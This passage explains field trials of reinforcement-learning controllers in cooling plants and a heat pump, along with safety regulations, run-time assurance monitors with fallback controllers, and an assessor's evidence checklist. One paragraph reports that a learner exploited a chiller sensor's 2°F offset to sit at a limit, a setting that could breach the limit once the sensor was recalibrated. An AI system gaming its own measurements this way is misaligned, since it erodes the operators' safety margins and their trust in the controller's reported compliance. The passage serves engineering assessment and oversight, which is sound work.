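Cooling plants are well suited to learning during operation because temperatures change slowly and operators already have a rule-based controller to fall back on. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in unusual detail two three-month trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. The learning controller and Trane's existing rules ran the plant on alternate days, and the analysis compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Under the learning controller, energy use was 9 per cent lower at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a mixed-use building, and describes the evidence as two field experiments,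 not a lasting rollout.

Every five minutes the controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that had limits. The controller discarded a combination if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. In 5 per cent of decisions it chose a promising but uncertain combination. It retrained the networks daily.

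The building management system checked every command and could change it. Control returned automatically to the existing rules if the learner violated a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Staff could also switch the learner off at any time, after which a Trane operator had to switch it on again. As a useful side effect, the alternating schedule exercised the handover to the old controller every other day.

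Luo and colleagues report that the learner met the measured limits about as often as the existing rules did. Both broke some limits, partly because engineers had set them too tightly. The trials cannot show which safeguard mattered, because equipment and weather kept changing and comparing versions of the controller would have taken longer than the trials lasted. The engineers also fixed software during the trials, which may explain part of the rise in savings over time.

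The plants drifted in ways similar to the worn actuator. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors also drift, and the learner exploited this. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so the learner set that chiller to 47°F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45°F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the learner or a safeguard responded.

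Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods on a home heat pump. Compared with a constant temperature setting, reinforcement learning saved 20.9 per cent of energy (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 38.3). Model predictive control, which plans with a model that engineers supply, saved 18.1 per cent (4.4 to 30.9). The intervals overlap so much that neither method clearly saves more energy. The researchers estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering effort in another house, but they found it difficult to start the controller safely.

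*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system that learns continuously on a device in the building and adjusts cooling valves every five minutes. One component forecasts the temperature of each space, a second chooses the valve settings, and a third estimates what would have happened without the intervention. The design limits how much one corrupt reading can affect the forecast. The paper validates the forecaster on eighteen months of data, enough to include seasonal change, but an accurate forecast alone does not make the valve settings safe.

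Such trials are still rare. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), an earlier review by Wang and Hong found that only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for building control included a trial in a real building. They named security and robustness among the obstacles.

### What safety rules allow

Rules for aircraft and machinery mostly keep the safety function fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train in advance and freeze for approval, and excludes learning in service.

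The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" and requires an independent body to assess them. It also forbids any change to the settings or rules of a safety function that could lead to a hazard, including changes made during a learning phase. A learner could therefore adjust a machine's speed within approved limits but not relax a limit that protects people.

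The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance for aircraft. Under this approach, an aircraft can use a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify, provided that a monitor can hand control to a trusted recovery function in time. This is the Simplex arrangement, and engineers who use it mainly have to show that the monitor and the recovery function still work after the aircraft has changed.

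### Evidence an assessor should request

| Evidence | An adequate answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | "The tilt stays within 3 in at least 99.9 per cent of ten-minute runs" | "The controller is safe" |
| The assumed drift rate and its source | At most 0.01 per day, from wear tests on 20 actuators, with repairs treated separately | A value chosen because it made the certificate work |
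| The age of the data | The oldest and newest records behind the current model, with the maintenance log | Only the number of records |
| The detection delay | Measured delays for several sizes of change, with the false-alarm rate | A test of one large, sudden fault |
| Tests of the fallback | Recovery on worn and repaired machines, from the worst state at which the monitor would switch | A test of the backup on a new machine at rest |

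The assessor should also check that the answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a safety margin was 0.9 when last measured ten days ago, and the assumed drift reduces it by 0.04 a day. The remaining margin is 0.5. If a fault now makes the machine drift four times as fast as assumed, that margin will last about three days. A monitor that takes a week to raise an alarm would be too slow, even if it rarely gave false alarms.

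The test of the fallback should cover the delay before the alarm, the switch to the backup, a period under the backup, and the return to the learned policy. The operator should repeat the test after each repair, because a repair can change the safe range of both the backup and the learned policy.
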